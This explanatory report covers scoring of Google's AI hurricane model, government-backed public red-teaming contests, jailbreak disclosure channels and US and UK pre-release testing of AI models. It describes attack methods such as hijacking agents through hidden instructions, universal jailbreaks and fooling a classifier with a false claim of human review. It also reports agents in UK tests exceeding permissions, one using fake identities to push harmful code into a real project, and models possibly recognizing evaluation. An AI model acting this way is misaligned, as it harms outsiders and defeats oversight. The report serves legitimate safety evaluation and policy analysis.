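| Eastern Pacific | Google | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Eastern Pacific | HAFS-A | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 |

Google's model roughly matched the official forecast in the Atlantic and did worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, where HAFS-A also beat it at four and five days. Norcross, who discloses a small role in designing Google's public presentation of the model, wrote that it had produced the best forecasts of 2025 for both track and strength. The center's figures support this claim for track at most lead times, but not for strength in the eastern Pacific.

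They also allow a check on Google's main claim. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) summarizes a paper on the model that *Nature* published in August 2026. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google describes the extra day as about a decade of progress.

The live Atlantic results for 2025 broadly agree at that range. Google's three-day track error was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the European model's two-day error of 65.2. But Google's five-day error was much larger than the European model's four-day error. Google's gain over the official three-day forecast was smaller, at less than half a day, because the center's forecasters already did better than any single older model.

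### The 2026 season

The model's track forecasts did even better in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gives scores through September 6. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled them for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Google's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's, with the largest gap at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones.

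The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, the center's blend of models, which weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its usual errors. As of June 2026, HCCA had no Google component, according to the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026). A well-designed blend of older models could therefore still beat Google's model at predicting intensity. By then, the center had added Google's forecasts to some of its other blends for track, intensity and wind size.

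Hurricane Isaias, which made landfall near Destin, Florida, in October 2026, showed the same pattern. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while Google's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The center's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than Google's model did.

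### Why forecasters still decide

A forecast can have the smallest average error and still be hard to act on. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its predictions jumped back and forth before settling on a shift to the east. The official forecast moved steadily, and Franklin judged that it reached the right track sooner than Google's model did.

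Officials can't easily reverse a coastal evacuation order every six hours. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. Google's lead over the official forecast therefore partly reflects the forecasters' choice to wait and see whether a sudden change is real before following it.

Forecasters also have evidence that the model doesn't use directly. Brown told AFP that specialists, unlike an algorithm, examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. They decide which models best fit the storm, and then have to explain what it will do to people on the ground.

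Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is probably the best example of the center working with Google's model. The center gave nearly three days' notice that Melissa would arrive as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. According to Norcross, a consistent forecast from Google's model encouraged it to do so. Reinhart confirms in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that Google's model was the best one for Melissa's track, about as good as the official forecast or slightly better. But for intensity, the official forecast had smaller errors than every model's forecast up to four days ahead.

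### Public scoring as a check on the supplier

Google can't choose easy test cases, because the storms that will test the model haven't formed yet. The center issues a new forecast for each active storm every six hours, and each prediction can be checked within five days. In 2025 the center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic and 298 for the eastern Pacific. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) gave preliminary Atlantic scores as the season was ending, and the full report followed in March. By contrast, the 40,000 molecules from the drug-design experiment were never made, so nobody could score them.

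The center also has decades of experience judging forecasting tools and many rival models to compare with Google's, which matters because AI models differ widely in quality. The European Centre's AI model predicted tracks very well in 2025 but showed no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, acknowledge that such models persistently underestimate storms. Their correction cut the European model's intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. An agency without its own scores might have trusted Google's model and the European one equally.

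Public scores also constrain the agency. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes the official forecast as more skillful than any individual model. The center's tables show that its official track forecasts were not more skillful than Google's in 2025, though they had generally been more skillful than those of older models. The center also reported missing both its Atlantic performance targets for two-day forecasts that year, with a track error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52 and an intensity error of 13.7 knots against a goal of 10.

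Cangialosi, Martinez and Franklin, who score the forecasts, co-authored the *Nature* paper with Google, as did Hogsett. The companies that tested Microsoft's altered proteins had the same kind of tie to Microsoft, but outsiders can recheck hurricane scores more easily. The scoring method is fixed and published, Google's past predictions can be downloaded, and large errors, such as putting a storm in the wrong state, are hard to hide.

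### What good scores leave unsettled

Forecasters can score the model's accuracy, but Lowry told Meszaros that they don't know why it gets a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this made meteorologists "a little uncomfortable". Google doesn't fully know either. The model uses a 28-kilometer grid, which specialists had thought too coarse for good intensity forecasts, and Google DeepMind calls its accuracy at that resolution an open research question.

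This is a bigger problem for rare storms than for ordinary ones. A model that is very accurate on average could still fail on an unusual hurricane, and a few seasons don't include enough of the worst storms to rule that out. Hogsett says it takes a long time to evaluate a new model fully and warns against judging one by a single success. In August 2026 Google released the model's code and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so outside researchers can now run it and look for such failures.

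The release also makes the center less dependent on Google, which runs the model and could otherwise withdraw it. The August release did not include Google's newest system, WeatherNext 3, which was still experimental in September. But the center also uses AI models from the National Weather Service and the European Centre, and NOAA has a similar research agreement with another company, Silurian AI.

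Forecasters still need physics-based models, even when AI forecasts are good. Brown pointed out that developers trained the AI on a baseline built with these models. Hogsett added that the two kinds of model make different errors, which helps forecasters judge how uncertain a prediction is.

Staffing is a less technical worry. Engadget's *Google DeepMind is sharing its AI forecasts with the National Weather Service* reported at the launch that the Trump administration had already cut the Weather Service's staff, even as Google described its models as a support for human forecasters. Hogsett's answer to whether AI will replace them is "a resounding 'no'". The forecasters also test each new version of Google's model and decide how far to rely on it, so the center needs them even if the model keeps improving.

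## Public red-teaming events backed by governments

Governments that don't want to depend on a few firms to find AI risks can ask many outsiders to look for them. Since 2023, several have backed public red-teaming events, in which dozens or thousands of people test AI models that mostly come from companies.

### DEF CON, August 2023

The first large event took place at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with White House support. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that specializes in testing AI with the public, organized the event. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers whose models participants could attack: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

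Participants had 50 minutes to try 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The tasks included making a model get its sums wrong, invent an American law or reveal a hidden credit card number. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, which is 42% of submissions (the slides give 45.39%) and 15% of all conversations.

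Few of these findings could have been unforeseen, because the organizers had described nearly every kind of failure in advance. Contestants also chose their own tasks, and many preferred the ones that felt like a game. The credit card task drew 2,350 conversations, while the task of finding harmful behavior that appeared only in languages other than English drew 414, and the one on false information about citizens' rights drew 275. CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems. Those gaps were worth showing in public, but the event mostly measured known weaknesses.

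The organizers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus (Crouse, 2023, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*). Humane Intelligence later published a dataset of the conversations, so no company could keep the results to itself. The dataset became the basis for a 2024 program that paid people to find flaws (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*). Developers have since replaced the 2023 models, so the figures are now of historical interest.

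The 2024 contest at DEF CON was better designed for finding unforeseen risks. Participants tested a single model and had to report flaws missing from its model card, the developer's description of what the model can do and where it fails. This rule came close to requiring that a risk be new. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the event "less flashy and more procedural". Participants used Inspect, a free testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

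### The unpublished CAMLIS report

In September and October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, opened a round of online testing to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel guide make mistakes and a television guide reveal spoilers. Humane Intelligence, which ran the round with NIST, then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for an October event at CAMLIS, a security conference in Arlington, Virginia.

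Four companies submitted systems to the CAMLIS event. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes an August 2025 Wired article, lists the systems as Meta's Llama model, Synthesia's avatar generator, the modeling platform Anote and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

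The testers also had to judge whether NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI was usable, and they found some of its categories too vague. This was probably the easiest finding for NIST to act on, because it could rewrite its own guide without any company's cooperation.

*unofficial publication* (2025), a participant's blog post, confirms that the testers wrote the report and that it was never published. Several people told Wired that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such work had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the evidence for the motive comes mostly from anonymous sources. In October 2025 the organizers still referred to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST did publish a report on the wider pilot project. *Assessing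 Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the procedure for testing seven applications from five organizations.

Company representatives attended the CAMLIS event, so the four firms could learn about flaws in their own products, but their customers and competitors could not. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration then called for this kind of testing, but also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its risk framework. An agreement on a publication date, signed before the testing began, would have made it harder for officials of either party to shelve the report.

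### Military clinicians test medical AI

The US Defense Department organized its exercise around two uses for which it might buy language models, summarizing doctors' notes and powering a chatbot that gives medical advice. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three popular models and recorded over 800 possible flaws and biases. Humane Intelligence ran this exercise too.

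Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) keeps the department's wording, which calls the findings only "potential" and doesn't separate a dangerous error about a drug from an awkward phrase. The total works out to about four findings per participant and gives little indication of how safe the models were.

The crowd came from the military health system, so the only outside technologists were the organizers and the models' developers. That suited the question, because a clinician is more likely than an AI engineer to notice that a summary has left out an allergy. The department was also the likely customer, so it could act on what it learned by refusing to buy a product, without needing a new law. It expected the exercise to produce datasets for testing future vendors' products and to shape its policies, according to CDO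 Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025).

### Singapore's tests in Asian languages

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published far more than the American agencies did. In November 2024 it brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and in December 308 more people took part online. They tested Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION for cultural bias, without knowing which model was which. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these results:

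| Round | Responses that testers flagged | Responses that graders accepted | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Online | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

The participants had to behave like ordinary users. A tester asked one model which of Singapore's ethnic districts was likely to have the most crime, and got the answer that neighborhoods with many immigrants tend to have more crime.

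IMDA acknowledges that few people will be surprised to find cultural bias in AI, but the details were newer. Before the event, the experts listed the prejudices that mattered most in their own countries, including caste prejudice in India and bias against the young in Vietnam. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a widely used American test, has nine categories of bias but none for caste, so a developer who relied on it could have missed caste bias.

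Two of the headline figures from the in-person round are weaker evidence than they seem. In 86% of accepted cases, the tester needed only one prompt, but the rules encouraged participants to look for quick failures by giving three points for a success with one prompt and only one point for a success with three. Regional languages produced 69% of accepted cases and English 31%, which suggests that safeguards work less well outside English. However, many testers were more comfortable in their own language, and different people graded the English and regional-language cases. IMDA calls the results indicative and says that grading was the hardest part of the project because graders disagreed about what counts as harmful.

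IMDA published the method for others to copy and planned to turn the data into automated tests. India's national AI program was considering a similar exercise. In 2026 IMDA ran a second challenge, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, to test whether AI applications leak data they should protect. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed more than an hour to extract the data from one application in English but got it at once in Khmer. This is a single case, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the full study also found weaker protection in regional languages. Including the CAMLIS result for Llama, three exercises have had similar results.

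### A longer contest with 13 models

Participants in a later contest had far more attempts than the visitors to DEF CON. The security company Gray Swan invited the public to hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. The attackers hid instructions in the material an agent read, as in the water-plant example. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, counts more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people, or roughly 600 each. The attackers succeeded at least once against each of the 13 frontier models.

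More capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. A flaw found in one company's best-defended model may therefore also exist in its competitors' models.

The American testing center and the UK AISI helped analyze the data, together with several of the developers. The American center also receives data from the contest, including the attack strategies, which it plans to use in its own tests. The government can recheck this data without asking a developer, which it could not do with a count of 800 findings.

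### What crowds find and what they miss

Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' own testers are often too similar and rely on the developers' categories of harm. The evidence from Singapore supports this, at least for language and culture. A company could hire a Khmer speaker or an army doctor, but it first has to realize it needs one. A government can often recruit such people through its own universities, hospitals and partner agencies.

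A crowd's failure to find flaws in a system proves very little. One practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, where a positive result is probably right but a negative one leaves you unsure. Singh and colleagues also object that the public can test only finished systems and has no say while developers are building them. Participants' skill also varies widely. One participant at a 2024 event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, thought most people in the room were beginners and were overwhelmed by the material.

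Testers who can only type questions into a model will also miss some flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that rigorous testing often requires a version of the model from before its safety training, some view of its internal calculations, and a guarantee that the developer won't change it during testing. Companies rarely give outsiders any of these. Public events are also unsuitable for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because the organizers would have to show strangers the answer. Governments need agreements with developers for that kind of testing.

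Opening red-teaming to the public doesn't remove the risk of capture either. At DEF CON, at CAMLIS and in Singapore, developers chose whether to take part. The events also relied heavily on one nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, which helped run the 2023 DEF CON contest, both NIST-linked rounds, the military exercise and Singapore's first challenge. Several of its staff also co-wrote Kennedy's paper, which recommends such events to governments. Their argument may still be sound, but an agency that always hires the same nonprofit will tend to get the same kind of test.

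Participants may give away more than they receive. A community college student told Singh and colleagues that the companies at DEF CON appeared to be listening to communities but might be "just harvesting data". The organizers later published the data, which at least lets outsiders use it too.

### The legal risk for uninvited testers

A government may learn more from a tester whom no company invited, but that person takes a legal risk. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work of looking for safety flaws. A company could close a tester's account without explanation. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author, after he tested whether its image generator copied existing work.

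A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. It is unclear how either law applies to testing an AI model, and that uncertainty deters testers. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and somebody who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not count as a security researcher.

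Nobody knows how much research these rules prevent. Longpre and co-authors relied on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, and they admit that this leaves out anyone who gave up on such research altogether. They would also benefit from the change they propose.

Their proposal is a safe harbor, meaning a promise of protection for anyone who follows agreed rules. It has two parts:

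- **Legal protection.** The company promises not to sue good-faith testers who report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- **Protection for accounts.** The company promises not to penalize such testers' accounts. A university or another independent body approves testers in advance, or the company offers a transparent way to appeal a suspension.

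Criminals could claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argue that they would gain nothing by it, because the protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because if a model gives somebody dangerous instructions, a review two weeks later comes too late. For the most dangerous subjects, approving testers in advance seems better, even though it excludes some honest ones. It also matters who picks the bodies that approve testers, because a company could choose only friendly ones.

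A company's promise can't protect testers from criminal law. In some countries it is illegal to generate certain images even as a test, and only a government can make an exception.

Companies have only partly adopted the idea. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained ambiguous. In March 2024 Meta and Anthropic still reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that such protections may still not clearly cover jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model help with requests its safeguards are meant to block.

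### Where to send a report

A tester who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a common reporting system, according to MIT News's summary of Wired's coverage. Testers would use a standard form, large developers would set up a way to receive it, and companies would share information about flaws that affect more than one of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes related advice for governments, including that they favor AI systems tested by outsiders when deciding what to buy.

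Part of the system now exists in FLARE-AI, a free tool that prepares one report for every developer, security body and database that a flaw concerns. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it in July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The form has six required questions and up to 30 optional ones. Anthropic and Google were among the organizations that advised on the tool. But at its release it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few recipients, and developers don't have to read them.

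Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI in October 2025 with evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Google objects that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a program for reporting individual flaws is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about how to fix these problems, officials and other developers might still need to be warned about them. Companies may also stay silent because they fear liability, since a written record of a danger could help someone who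 later sues.

OpenAI and Anthropic require testers in their programs for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to sign a confidentiality agreement with no time limit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say such agreements prevent a tester from telling a government or another affected developer about a jailbreak. Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks, which followed a dispute over its Claude Fable 5 model, has no such agreement. Anyone can submit a report, warn other companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

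Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has first-hand experience of these channels and an interest in how they develop. He and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and later allow publication. It would resemble the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. A central store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves. Under their plan, developers would also fund the rewards, which could give them influence over the grading. As a simpler first step, the companies could amend their confidentiality agreements so that a tester who finds a dangerous flaw may always report it to a government.

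## Government testing of AI models before release in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain have voluntary agreements with developers for tests that are too dangerous for a public event. A small center in the Commerce Department does the American testing. The department founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and renamed it again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its British counterpart is UK AISI.

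In these tests, government employees look for the dangers themselves, so they don't have to rely on a company's claims about what a model can do. But they can only test what a company agrees to give them access to.

### How a testing agreement works

In August 2024 the US center signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that each provided for access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The center also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with UK AISI.

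Government testers can get much deeper access to a model than ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave British testers that year prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and a version of the model without certain guardrails. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users for misuse. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that they could continue testing.

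Anthropic gave the American and British testers models with every level of protection, from none to full. It also gave them a record of known weaknesses and the scores its filters assigned to each attempt, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Developers remove safeguards for these tests so that testers can see what a criminal could gain if the safeguards failed. Testing the protected model mainly shows whether the safeguards held that day. Access to an unprotected model also helps testers attack the safeguards, because they can develop an attack on it first and then refine the attack against stronger defenses. Ordinary criminals may be unable to develop such an attack, because they have no unprotected model to practice on and the company would probably close their accounts.

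The developer and the government both see the results. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, reports that evaluators from other agencies may take part. These evaluators give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and the public is unlikely to learn the results of those tests.

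An agency that objects to a release can only try to persuade the company. Suppose the US center finds, three days before a launch, that a new model gives a beginner real help with a dangerous pathogen. The center can warn the developer and the rest of the government. The developer can delay the launch, strengthen the safeguards or go ahead anyway.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article arguing for a stronger center, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. Other officials may have powers to act. The Commerce Department, for example, imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the center's tests seem to have had little influence on that decision.

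### From two companies to five

The center nearly closed before it could expand. In February 2025, a month after President Donald Trump returned to office, Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for". The administration reportedly planned to fire as many as 500 of the about 3,400 employees at NIST, the center's parent body.

The center survived with a new name and a changed purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name that June and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He said the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial AI secure.

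On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

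By the May announcement, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had not yet released and others on models already released. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total does not show how many evaluations led a company to change anything.

The center's current instructions may discourage it from looking for unforeseen risks. Its mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tells it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Officials already know about these serious dangers, but an engineer who suspects a new kind of failure usually can't demonstrate it until somebody has spent time investigating it.

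Under the same statement, the center is to serve as the industry's main point of contact in the government and guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. The center will have difficulty examining the industry strictly while also defending it abroad.

Britain also narrowed its institute's work. In February 2025, the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group in London, told Fortune (2025) that ministers no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. Singapore's red-teaming challenge had recently looked for that kind of harm.

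### What government testers found

The best public evidence that these agreements work comes from July 2025, when the US center attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and other software on a person's behalf. The center found two security flaws that were new to OpenAI. Its team at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws, but then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack like those in Gray Swan's contest.

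The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The center's staff could find this attack because they knew both conventional computer security and AI. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped them understand how it worked, but they tested attacks on the released product. If the agreement had covered only the weeks before launch, they might have missed the attack.

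UK AISI worked on a different problem, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, its testers met OpenAI's staff about once a week. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including several universal jailbreaks, each a single method for getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a new universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

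Government testers also found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, the AI filters that look for attempts to misuse its models. They got past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched that weakness. When they found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, Anthropic redesigned the whole system instead of blocking that one method. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that a few examples can sometimes help a developer stop a whole class of jailbreaks.

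The public knows about these findings mostly from the companies whose systems had the flaws. UK AISI published only a short notice, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which directs readers to the two companies' websites, as does NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Both agencies endorsed the work in general terms, so the companies' accounts are probably accurate. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, and they had good reason to choose ones they had fixed.

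In later disclosures, the companies gave the US center less credit. Transformer reports that the 2026 system cards (the developers' accounts of their safety tests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that the US center found. The US center may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately to officials. Outsiders can't tell which, because developers decide what goes into a system card.

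### A test that reached a real project

In the summer of 2026 UK AISI made a more surprising discovery, partly by accident, while testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against such attacks. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and made up identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it.

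That person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. UK AISI said the setup did not resemble commercial use. Still, the incident is good evidence of how an agent may behave with internet access and few restrictions. A test made only of questions and answers would not have revealed this behavior. The incident also showed that safety testing can put outsiders at risk. Anthropic blamed both the model's behavior and failures in security controls, and paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened containment and monitoring.

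Anthropic later reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with the next version, Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, but cautioned that this simulation doesn't predict real behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized they were being evaluated. If they recognized the evaluation, a good result before release would be weaker evidence of how a model behaves afterwards. A developer has an interest in crediting the training, so it is useful that a government tester has the evidence to dispute that explanation.

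### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, differed because each side had knowledge that the other lacked. NNSA's experts knew which questions could suggest work on a weapon, but much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic knew how to build a filter and how people use its Claude models, but it had to protect its users' data.

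NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on invented conversations, so the tests did not expose nuclear secrets or real users. They used more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

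Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The only errors were therefore missed dangerous prompts, which made up 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and 3.8% of the total. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73% of the prompts were dangerous and 27% were harmless, or about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300.

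Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45).

The false-alarm rate matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If a million people asked Claude about nuclear topics and 100 of them wanted a weapon, the classifier would catch about 95 of those 100. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

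When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it did flag harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussion of the news. The classifier also flagged requests from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Those requests were a better test than the invented prompts, though red-teamers may phrase their requests less carefully than someone with a real plan.

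Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has worked in nuclear safety, calls the project security theater. She argues that a model is limited by its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, it contains none to protect. The classifier could still be useful if a model can combine scattered public facts into something more dangerous than any one of them. The year of red-teaming should have shown whether Claude can do that, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't report the results. Without them, outsiders can judge how well the classifier sorts conversations but not how much danger it prevents.

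NNSA benefited more from this arrangement than an agency that only receives a company's report, because it defined what counted as dangerous and checked the labels itself. Anthropic therefore could not decide on its own what counted as success. The company gained a safeguard it could not have built alone and a good public example of cooperation with the government. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

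### Budget, staff and influence

The US center is much smaller than UK AISI, though most of the companies they test are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. It says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

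| | US center | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80–90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times the US center's |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Public reports | Mostly stopped since June 2026 | Continuing |
| Leadership in late 2026 | An acting director who also runs NIST | Close ties to the prime minister's office and the intelligence service GCHQ |

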